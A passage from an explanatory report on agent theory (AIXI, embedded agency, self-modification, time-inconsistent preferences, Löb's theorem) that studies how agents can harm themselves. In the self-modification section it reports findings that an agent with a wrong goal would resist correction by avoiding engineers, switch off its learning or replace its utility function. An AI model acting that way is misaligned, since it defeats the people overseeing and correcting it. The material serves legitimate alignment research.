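The order has reversed because after death there is no reward to subtract from. For an agent that always gets another percept, subtracting the same amount from every reward would lower every option's total equally and leave the order unchanged. The designer could fix the reversal by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward to −1 as well. The three values would then be −60, −64 and −100, and the robot would stay in the dock again.

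Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows the true probabilities avoids any action certain to kill it at once, provided its rewards are never negative and it has some option worth more than zero. They also prove that if all its rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

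Dropping the anvil is the best way for the robot with negative rewards to achieve its goal, so the action isn't self-defeating. The language models that learned to drown on the island were in a similar position. In both cases the designer probably wanted something else. The same goes for an agent that gives itself high rewards by using a "delusion box", an imaginary device for altering its own inputs.

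An agent that doesn't know the true probabilities has a further problem, because it can learn only from risks it survives. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its outings are perfectly safe and a 50% chance that each one carries a 10% risk of death. After it survives 20 outings, the odds that they are dangerous have fallen from even to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, and its estimate of the chance of dying on the next outing has dropped from 5% to about 1%. Each update is sound, since survival is more likely if the outings are safe. But if they are dangerous, the robot will never get evidence that corrects its estimate, because the only such evidence is its own death.

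Martin and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows shrinks to zero, however dangerous the world is. AIXI can still believe that a different action would kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it never gets the evidence of survival that would make jumping seem safe.

Missing probability counts against the claim that AIXI can't represent its own death at all. But the proof that an agent avoids death assumes the agent already knows which actions are fatal. AIXI would have to learn that dropping the anvil on itself is fatal, and Bensinger's point about program length still applies to that learning.

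### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

The most radical fix is to remove the boundary between agent and world. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embeddedness. In the most extreme, the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the computer that runs its world, and the world can overwrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter think this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

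Another approach keeps the boundary but makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. This is difficult because a program with access to predictions about itself can do the opposite of what they say it will do. For example, it could query whether it will print 1 with a probability of more than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers such questions consistently, even about programs that query it. For this program, it answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where the oracle's definition allows either answer.

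Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that considers every program with access to the oracle. This AIXI is no harder to compute than those programs, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach, partly because a real computer could produce guesses that converge on the answers of one such oracle. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would handle repeated improvements to itself. The theory also doesn't yet cover a robot that has lost half its memory.

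A third proposal gives the agent a model of its own policy. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called *Self-AIXI*, which has one set of hypotheses about the world and another about how it behaves. Let w(ν) be its current degree of belief in a world ν and ω(π) its current degree of belief that it follows a policy π. Its estimate of the value of an action is

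Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π) w(ν) Qπν(h, a), summed over all policies π and worlds ν

where Qπν(h, a) is the value of taking action a in world ν and following policy π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimate, adds it to the history and updates its beliefs about its own behaviour. It looks for the best action only at the present step, and predicts its later actions instead of assuming that they will be the best ones.

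In the whisky example, walking steadily after drinking gave a total of 51 points, lurching gave 14, and going round the whisky gave 44. An agent whose record implies that it lurches nine times in ten after drinking estimates the value of drinking at 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.7, so it goes round. An agent that assumes it will act as well as possible after drinking uses 51 instead, so it drinks. Catt and colleagues' proofs don't cover this example, because their Self-AIXI always carries out the action it selects, unlike a drunk agent.

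Their main result is that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as Self-AIXI gains experience. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, and that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that unusual actions don't lead it into situations where it performs much worse than usual. Catt and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold except in exotic cases, but left open which interesting sets of policies satisfy the first. Wyeth and Hutter report that reflective oracles provide such a set.

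Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI but no better, so in this setting an agent doesn't need a model of its own policy to perform well. Such a model is useful because it replaces a search through every possible future with a prediction. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two. But Self-AIXI starts with independent beliefs about the world and about its own policy. It can learn that it behaves strangely after certain percepts, but it doesn't start from a single hypothesis in which the same physical laws govern the anvil and the machine that chooses its actions.

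### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter examine what they consider the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* uses programs that print the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so one set of rules has to account for both. To predict the result of an action, the agent takes the programs that match the history and that action, and checks which percepts usually come next.

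Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about what sort of world it is in. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to work in a building where robots go out on nine mornings in ten or in one where they go out on one morning in ten. When joint AIXI considers going out, it raises the probability of the first building from 50% to 90%, whereas AIXI would leave it at 50%. Wyeth and Hutter relate joint AIXI's method to *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. This method can mislead the robot. If the first building has a sound roof, the robot may go out because robots that go out tend to have dry floors, even though going out does nothing to the roof.

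Researchers long assumed that joint AIXI would fail but didn't prove it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that its predictions can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept is a reward equal to the action, either 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the model's predictions of the next reward never become reliable, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual model keeps that probability above a fixed positive level.

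The actions in this proof follow a pattern that no program can produce, as if an opponent had chosen them to confuse the model. Wyeth and Hutter allow such sequences because joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation harder than any in its hypotheses, so it is not guaranteed to be able to predict its own actions. But nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They also prove a more encouraging result about *normalisation*, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. An environment is deterministic if the history and the action fix the next percept. With normalisation, joint AIXI's model learns any deterministic environment on its list, provided that the percepts never stop. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an opponent chooses the actions.

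In the simple environment, the normalised model ends up favouring the right reward over the wrong one, so the two theorems together imply that the original model's lasting error comes from the missing probability. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which means the agent keeps expecting to die in a world where nothing can kill it. Normalisation corrects this by removing the missing probability, but it does so even in worlds where the danger is real. A designer who wanted the normalised agent to account for the danger of the anvil would have to add an explicit percept for death.

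Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in ordinary environments when it chooses its own actions. They also describe its decision rule as somewhat short-sighted because, although it plans ahead, it ignores the actions it plans to take later when it predicts the next percept.

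*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint prediction into a broader theory. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, its way of learning and its surroundings. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even in a world that keeps changing. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while still considering every computable universe.

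Meulemans and colleagues' agents also expect similar agents to behave alike. The agents favour simple hypotheses, and a universe in which two robots run the same decision procedure takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they run unrelated procedures. The researchers use this mainly to explain cooperation. Two copies of an agent can each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, so both may cooperate in games where the standard game-theoretic solution is for both to defect.

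The same reasoning might allow the inference that Bensinger thought AIXI couldn't make. A robot that saw an anvil crush another robot of the same design, which then stopped acting, could take this as evidence that it would also stop acting if an anvil landed on it. It would be using a model of itself as one machine among others, and it wouldn't have to be hit first. But it might not reach this conclusion in time, because the theory guarantees convergence only in the long run.

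## Predicting what one will do later

An agent that predicts an anvil would stop it can leave the anvil alone. An action is harder to judge if it leaves the agent running and does harm only through what the agent does next. Suppose that one evening the floor-cleaning robot can have its leaking tank mended at once, which would leave the floor wet for an hour, or wait until noon the next day, when the repair would not wet the floor. Waiting is better if the robot stays in its dock the next morning. But it goes out at nine on schedule, whatever it planned the night before, so by noon it will have leaked for three hours.

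A planner that assumes it will make the best choice at every later step expects to stay in the dock, so it waits. A planner that predicts what it will actually do expects to lose three dry hours, so it has the tank mended that evening. Both may have the same correct beliefs about the tank, the leak and the floor, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do. The update rules of Q-learning and Sarsa differ in much the same way. The two planners' estimates are equal if the agent will make the best choice at every later step, but differ if its policy is faulty or if the action it is considering would change the policy, as drinking the whisky did. An action that changes the agent's later policy or goals is a *self-modification*.

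### Three ways to value a change to oneself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models such actions by giving every action two parts. One part does something in the world, such as mopping. The other selects either the policy that will choose the next action or the *utility function*, which expresses the agent's goal by scoring each step between 0 and 1. An agent that selects its current policy and utility function again leaves itself unchanged. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A Q-learning robot that updates its table is still following the same policy, because the policy includes the rule for updating the table.

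Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they calculate the value of an action. Let u be the agent's utility function before the action and u′ its utility function afterwards, and let π and π′ be its policies before and afterwards. V(π, u) is the value, as scored by u, of following the policy π from the next step on. If the agent makes no further changes, the three calculations are

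Hedonistic: u′ + γV(π, u′)

Ignorant: u + γV(π, u)

Realistic: u + γV(π′, u)

A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, no matter what it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the actions of the policy it will actually have.

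Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot can earn at most 0.6 points at every step, which has a value of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. The robot is considering a rewiring that would let it mop as usual during the present step but make it earn nothing from the next step on. An ignorant robot gives this a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same value it gives to leaving itself alone. A realistic robot gives it 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6. The robot could also replace its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. A hedonistic robot gives this a value of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

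| What the robot does to itself | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopts a policy that earns nothing from the next step on | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sets its utility to 1 for every situation, and then stops mopping | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility to a constant 1. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ). In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function. After that, it gets a perfect score whatever happens on the board. The result holds even if the agent predicts its later actions correctly, so accurate self-prediction doesn't protect a goal if the agent will judge the outcome by a different one.

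Whether this change is self-defeating depends on what counts as the robot's goal. Setting its utility to 1 defeats the goal of a dry floor but fully achieves the goal of being satisfied later, which is what the robot's calculation maximises. If that is its goal, the robot is like the one that earned a point for every puddle, and the fault is in the goal.

For an ignorant agent, every self-modification has the same value as no self-modification, so its best policy may or may not include a harmful one. The proof assumes that a modification affects what the agent expects to perceive, and how its utility function scores events, only through the actions that follow. It also assumes that the available policies do not depend on earlier modifications. An ignorant agent that ruins itself therefore does so by accident. Because it values the options equally, a tiny incentive would be enough to sway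 it. If the rewiring also saved the robot 0.01 points of battery power, an ignorant robot would prefer it. The five points for drinking the whisky were a larger incentive of the same kind.

Everitt and colleagues prove a reassuring result for realistic agents. If an agent starts with a policy that is exactly optimal by the realistic calculation, and the same assumption about perception and scoring holds, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. The agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, so a new policy that acted worse after any of them would have a lower expected value, and an optimal agent wouldn't select it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the agent's own actions would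 never lead to, and a new policy might behave badly in them.

### Knowing about a change and using the knowledge

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they already know how each action would modify them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more useful theory would let agents learn it. A realistic robot that didn't know what the rewiring did would make the same choice as an ignorant one.

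But the knowledge isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still use the ignorant calculation. Suppose the robot's world model correctly predicts that Unit 7 will drive in circles after the rewiring, and the robot has also worked out that it is Unit 7. It could answer an engineer's questions about the rewiring correctly. If its planner still uses the present policy to predict the robot's later actions, it will still give the rewiring a value of 6. To fix this, the engineer would have to change the calculation that turns facts into choices, because giving the robot more facts wouldn't help. The same is true of the robot that prints a sentence about its leaking tank and then fills the tank.

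So an agent can fail to recognise this kind of harm even with a model of its own later policy. Offering the robot the rewiring would reveal this failure, which a test that relied on the robot's answers would miss.

If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because a corrected agent would do worse by the current utility function. The robot that earns a point for each puddle it mops would predict that, if its goal were a dry floor, it would have its tank mended and find fewer puddles to mop. It would therefore avoid the engineer to protect its current goal. This is not self-defeating, because it harms the owner's goal rather than the robot's. For the same reason, a realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning.

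Everitt and colleagues mention another risk, which can hurt the agent itself. Random exploration usually lowers the utility a learner expects, so a realistic agent may switch it off. The robot that attributes its puddles to the time of day would consider every trial morning in the dock a waste. It could correctly predict that it would never stay in again after switching off exploration. But that prediction wouldn't correct its mistake about the effects of its actions, and it might never discover the mistake because it would no longer stay in.

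### Learning from one's own record

A realistic agent has to work out what a changed version of itself would do. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent with limited computing power often can't. A robot can only slowly calculate what it would calculate with twice the memory, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. The usual way of planning also applies the agent's present prediction model to every later step, so it can't represent the agent's predictions getting better after an upgrade or worse after damage.

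Hibbard proposes a *self-modelling agent* that looks back instead. It calculates how well things went after each of its past actions, learns a model that predicts these values from the actions, and then takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan beyond that action. Hibbard's full version scores outcomes by a model of human values, but the central calculation is simple. If the agent took an action n steps ago, counting the step of the action itself, and has since received utilities u₁ to uₙ, the action's value is

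(u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ) ÷ (1 − γⁿ)

The division makes short and long records comparable. A robot that earns 0.6 at every step gets a value of 6 after any number of steps. After the harmful rewiring, the value is 6 at first, because the record contains only the good step. It falls to about 3.2 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, and approaches the 0.6 that a realistic agent would have calculated beforehand. The robot doesn't need to predict its later actions to calculate these values, because the record already includes what it did.

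Like any trial-and-error learner, this robot must suffer damage to learn about it, and the lesson is useful only if somebody undoes the rewiring. Hibbard suggests a training stage in which the designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on the agent before it is free to choose for itself. An agent can also extrapolate from its record. Hibbard cites research that relates a chess program's rating to how many moves ahead it searches, which lets people predict how strong an improved program will be before they build it. An agent could similarly predict that more memory would help, without working out any of the decisions it would make with that memory.

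Hibbard also proves that an agent that maximises expected utility exactly, and never chooses at random, will not choose to modify itself. He doesn't think this proof applies to self-modelling agents, because they only approximate the best choice, don't calculate values in the way the proof requires, and sometimes choose at random so that others can't predict them, and because their surroundings can change them directly. He recommends estimating and reducing the chance of failure where no proof is possible.

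### A copy of one's own policy

Another way to learn from the past is to learn which actions one tends to take. Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, tested this in a simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a predator. In their terminology, a self-model is whatever supplies the agent's own likely actions when it imagines the future. Planning went as follows:

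1. The agent considered four possible next moves.
2. For each one, a world model predicted the next situation, and the self-model predicted what the agent would do there. This continued to a depth of four moves.
3. The agent chose the move that led to the best predicted future.

One type of agent used its ordinary learned policy as its self-model. Another used a separate network, a "distilled" copy that learned to predict the agent's actions from its past behaviour. At first, the agent with the copy reached the goal in 86.9% of test runs and the other in 85.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that didn't plan succeeded in 65.8%.

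Yoo and colleagues then added reflexes that overrode the agent's policy when the predator came too close. One made the agent flee. The other made it freeze, which was harmful because it could no longer escape. The policy did not produce these reflexes, so a planner that relied on it would wrongly predict that a freezing agent was going to dodge the predator. The copy, however, had learned from everything the agent did, including the freezing.

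| Reflex | No planning | Planning with the ordinary policy | Planning with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Freeze | 41.7% | 72.4% | 80.7% |
| Flee | About 97% | 97.8% | 92.6% |

*Share of test runs in which the agent reached the goal*

The copy helped with the harmful reflex, as Yoo and colleagues expected. An agent that knows it will freeze near the predator has a reason to stay further away, even though it never plans to freeze. This is the clearest experimental case in this report of an agent reducing self-inflicted harm by modelling its own later behaviour.

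Part of the copy's gain with the freezing reflex might come from wider exploration. The researchers give that explanation for why the copy also did much better without any reflex when they enlarged the map, succeeding 49.3% of the time on the largest one, against 18.3% for the other agent. However, the map in the reflex experiment seems to have been small enough for the two agents to perform equally well without a reflex. The success rates also don't measure how accurately either self-model predicted the freezing.

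With the fleeing reflex, the agent with the copy died in 6.4% of runs, compared with 2.0% for the agent that planned with its ordinary policy. Fleeing is probably close to what a good policy would do anyway, so a copy could add little and could still introduce errors. The agent that didn't plan did about as well as the one that planned with its ordinary policy, which suggests that the reflex already solved most of the problem. All of these results come from one simulated environment.

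### Small mistakes in choosing one's successor

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for realistic agents requires an agent that always makes the best choice. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens when an agent's choices are slightly worse. They call an agent an *ε-optimiser* if the value of what it does is at most ε below the best possible value.

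Suppose the robot's present value is 6, as before, and its margin of error, ε, is 0.1. Someone offers it a rewiring that will take effect in 39 steps and leave it earning nothing from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting lowers the robot's present value by 6 × 0.9³⁹, or just under 0.1. This loss is within the margin of error, so the robot could accept, even though its value will drop to zero when the rewiring takes effect.

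The general result follows in the same way. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. If the agent tolerates a loss of up to ε at the start, the loss at step t can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ))

The first quantity grows exponentially with t. The second is the most any agent could lose, since no agent's value can exceed it. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to this limit. The corresponding loss for an agent that can't modify itself stays at ε.

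This robot may predict its later behaviour perfectly. It accepts the rewiring because its calculation gives little weight to damage so far in the future. By the robot's initial goal, the choice is barely self-defeating. The damage matters more to a designer who wanted the floor dry for years and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

An agent that always does what seems best, but has a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor, won't choose a successor that looks worse to it, so its losses don't grow through self-modification. They can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 utility out of a possible 10. For a world model whose predictions are off by the same amount, Tětek and colleagues put the limit at about 1.65. In the worst case, the agent faces such a loss at every step.

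Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its small mistakes would make an agent more careful about modifying itself, because it would think about those mistakes with the same imperfect process that produces them. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world would do better. They also stress that their results describe the worst case. The agent in their model can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody is there to correct it.

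### People who disagree with their later selves

All these agents discount the future at a constant rate, so unlike most people, they agree with their later selves about what matters, unless they change their own goals. Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who discount a pleasure according to how far away it is generally won't keep to their spending plans, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless their discount rate is constant.

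A person who discounts at a constant rate gives next week the same weight relative to the week after, whether she compares them today or when next week arrives. A person who instead halves the value of everything that isn't immediate values the two weeks equally today. When next week comes, she values it twice as much as the week after and wants to change her plan. The passage of time has had the effect of a self-modification, though she did nothing to herself.

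Strotz called people who don't recognise that they will abandon their plans "spendthrifts". Those who do recognise it have two options. They can *precommit*, by removing later choices or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Or they can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. Planning consistently requires predicting one's own later choices. Strotz thought a person who keeps abandoning plans may learn to distrust herself, so the prediction could come from a record of past behaviour.

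*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) works out how much difference this prediction makes by comparing *naifs*, who believe they will keep their present preferences, with *sophisticates*, who know exactly how their preferences will change. Both have the same preferences and differ only in how accurately they predict their future ones.

In one of the examples, a person must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report, and will miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. The report brings the same delayed benefit whenever she writes it, so only the value of the film she misses matters. In a companion example, she has a coupon to see one of the same four films and must choose which. She gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later.

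| Week | Task, naive | Task, sophisticated | Treat, naive | Treat, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 now or 2.5 in week 2: waits | 3 now or 2.5 in week 2: waits | 3 now or 6.5 in week 4: waits | 3 now or 2.5 in week 2: takes it |
| 2 | 5 now or 4 in week 3: waits | 5 now or 6.5 in week 4: does it | 5 now or 6.5 in week 4: waits | Would take it: 5 now or 4 in week 3 |
| 3 | 8 now or 6.5 in week 4: waits | Would wait: 8 now or 6.5 in week 4 | 8 now or 6.5 in week 4: takes it | Would take it: 8 now or 6.5 in week 4 |
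| 4 | Has to do it, at a cost of 13 | | | |

The naive person always compares the present week with the best later one, because she expects to choose that later week when it comes. In week 1 she plans to write the report in week 2, then in week 2 she plans to write it in week 3, and she keeps putting it off until she misses the best film.

The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows that in week 3 she would put the report off until week 4. If she waited in week 2, she would therefore lose 13, which feels like a loss of 6.5, so she will write the report in week 2 and lose 5. Knowing this, she can safely wait in week 1. Someone who didn't favour the present would have written it in week 1 and lost 3.

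The naive person's first delay is self-defeating even by her own standards in week 1. Writing the report at once would cost her 3, while waiting leads to a cost of 13, which she counts as 6.5. She knows all the costs and can think about her goals and plans, but she doesn't notice the harm because she is wrong about what she will do in weeks 2 and 3.

With the coupon, accurate self-prediction makes things worse. The sophisticated person knows that in week 3 she would give in and see the film worth 8. In week 2, she would value that film at only 4, so she would settle for the one worth 5. In week 1, she values that one at only 2.5, so she sees the film worth 3. The naive person falsely believes that she will wait for the best film, so she holds out until week 3 and gets 8. A person who didn't favour the present would wait for the film worth 13.

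O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes by how a person would rank them in advance, giving every week equal weight. They admit that it is debatable which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. Here the comparison comes out the same either way, because even in week 1 a film worth 8 later is worth 4, more than the 3 that the sophisticated person gets. She predicts her later choices correctly and chooses the best option given them. But those later choices also depend on predictions, and each prediction that she won't wait makes her less willing to wait the week before.

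A sophisticated person can also overcorrect. In a third example, a paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, and the televised sport she would miss on those days is worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Saturday is best overall, with a net value of 10. But on Saturday she would compare 18/2 − 8 = 1 for writing the paper then with (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 for writing it on Sunday, and she would put it off. Foreseeing this on Friday, she chooses between writing it at once, which is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3, and writing it on Sunday, which is worth 2.5. She therefore writes it on Friday, and the paper is worse than the one she could have written on Saturday.

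O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that sophisticates never act later than naifs. Sophisticates always do at least as well as naifs when the cost is immediate, but either may do better when the reward is immediate. For example, a person who foresees giving in to a later temptation with a large delayed cost can avoid it by taking something less harmful first.

Even a slight preference for the present can do a lot of harm. Suppose a person gives later effort and rewards 90% of the weight of immediate ones, and the effort a task takes grows by 10% a week over 21 weeks. Waiting a week always seems slightly easier, because next week's effort counts as 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of this week's. A naive person therefore waits until the last week, when the task takes about 6.7 times the original effort, while a sophisticated person does it in the first week. If the value of a treat grows at the same rate, the naive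 person waits until week 20 and gets about 6.1 times its original value, while the sophisticated person takes it in the first week.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People who can't give up smoking often naively predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow. But people also book themselves into alcohol clinics and join savings clubs that lock up their money, which would make no sense if they expected to behave well anyway. In the film example, a sophisticated person offered a way to commit herself in week 1 to the best film would value it at 6.5 instead of 3, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3.5 for it. A naive person would give up nothing, because she already expects to see that film.

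## When reasoning about one's own reasoning goes wrong

The sophisticated film-goer predicted her later choices correctly and still did worse than the naive one, because her preferences shifted from week to week. Agents with stable goals can also do worse by reasoning about themselves. In the clearest examples, the agent has a reflective self-model that includes a complete copy of its own program, and this self-model is part of what leads it to the worse action.

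### Löb's theorem

Several of these examples depend on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system strong enough for arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, such as "this system can prove P". It would be convenient if the system could also prove, for every P, that if it can prove P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If □P stands for "the system can prove P", his theorem is

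□(□P → P) → □P

If the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it can prove P. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if the system can prove S, then P".

1. Suppose the system can prove S. It can check that proof, so it can also prove that it can prove S.
2. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
3. By assumption, a proof of P guarantees P. So if the system can prove S, then P.
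4. This conclusion is S itself, and the system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it has now proved S.
5. By step 2, it can therefore prove P.

Kurt Gödel's earlier result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If a system proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it can also prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that the system is consistent. But by Löb's theorem, any system that proves that conditional also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

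### Taking five dollars instead of ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

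Let P be "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". If the search for a proof of P is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though no such proof seems possible.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
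4. A proof of P would therefore guarantee P, and the agent can prove this by reading its own program.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent hasn't made a logical mistake, and more thought won't help. An agent that gave up early would have taken the ten by default.

P doesn't describe how the outcome depends on the action. Its second half is true only because the agent leaves the ten on the table. If an outsider made the agent take the ten, it would get 10 dollars. A Cartesian agent such as AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its action as a free input and compares the results. The embedded agent can deduce its own action, and then it has no sensible way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Conditional probabilities have the same problem. The probability of an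 outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take.

One fix is to have the agent search for proofs about both bills, shortest first. In this simple world, it quickly proves that taking the ten yields 10. But if the world's program is more complicated, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

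*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which the agent defies any proof that it will take a given action. If it proves that it will take the five, it takes the ten. A consistent system then contains no such proof, so P can't become true as it did in step 3. An agent that instead acts as such proofs predict can end up taking any action, whether it thinks of the proof itself or an adversary supplies it. But an agent that defies these proofs can never prove in advance what it will do, even to reassure a partner.

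Some people suggest that a real agent would always be a little unsure of its own action, since hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't ensure a reasonable answer. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may correctly expect a disaster if it goes right, since it would then be malfunctioning. If it keeps going left for this reason, it has confused the effects of the path with the effects of the damage, much as the undamaged robot wrongly attributed the puddles from visitors' umbrellas to its own outings.

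A more effective fix is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. But the agent will sometimes choose badly, and it will learn only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard whose interviewer can read her intentions. If she stole once at random, she might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but she won't get the job if her policy is to steal.

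People offered a five and a ten take the ten. Someone who knows she will do so may have a silly idea of what taking the five would involve, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because the five is the worse option anyway. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that theorists can't yet say how an agent inside the world should evaluate the actions it won't take, though they don't expect intelligent machines to take the five.

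Löb's theorem can also lead to good choices. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies it to programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and they do. As with the bad choices, a belief about what an agent will do helps make itself true, and whether this is good for the agent depends on the belief.

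### Trusting a later self too much

Suppose an agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same program. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe its reasoning in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. If the agent waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons like this at every step and never presses the button, a problem known as the *procrastination paradox*.

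The naive person who put off her report wrongly expected her later selves to share her present preferences. This agent's later selves do share its goal, but it wrongly treats their reasoning as sound even though each relies on the next.

In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an online discussion, one participant objects that the agent in the argument always leaves pressing the button to the next step, so it never gets pressed. If there were a deadline at step 100, the agent would press the button then because it could no longer put it off, and all its earlier selves would have been right to wait. Discounting also removes the paradox. If pressing the button is worth 1 point now and 0.99 at the next step, the agent should press it now. Another participant doubts that anyone would put off a task forever in real life. The reply is that a person sees at once that somebody has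 to press the button, even with infinitely many steps to come, so the formal theory misses something about human reasoning.

The agent would find this flaw hard to detect because its beliefs needn't contradict each other. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Such theories can be consistent, but only if they describe something other than the ordinary numbers. Roughly, an agent using such a theory could believe that somebody presses the button at a step that comes after every step it could count to.

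### Trusting a later self too little

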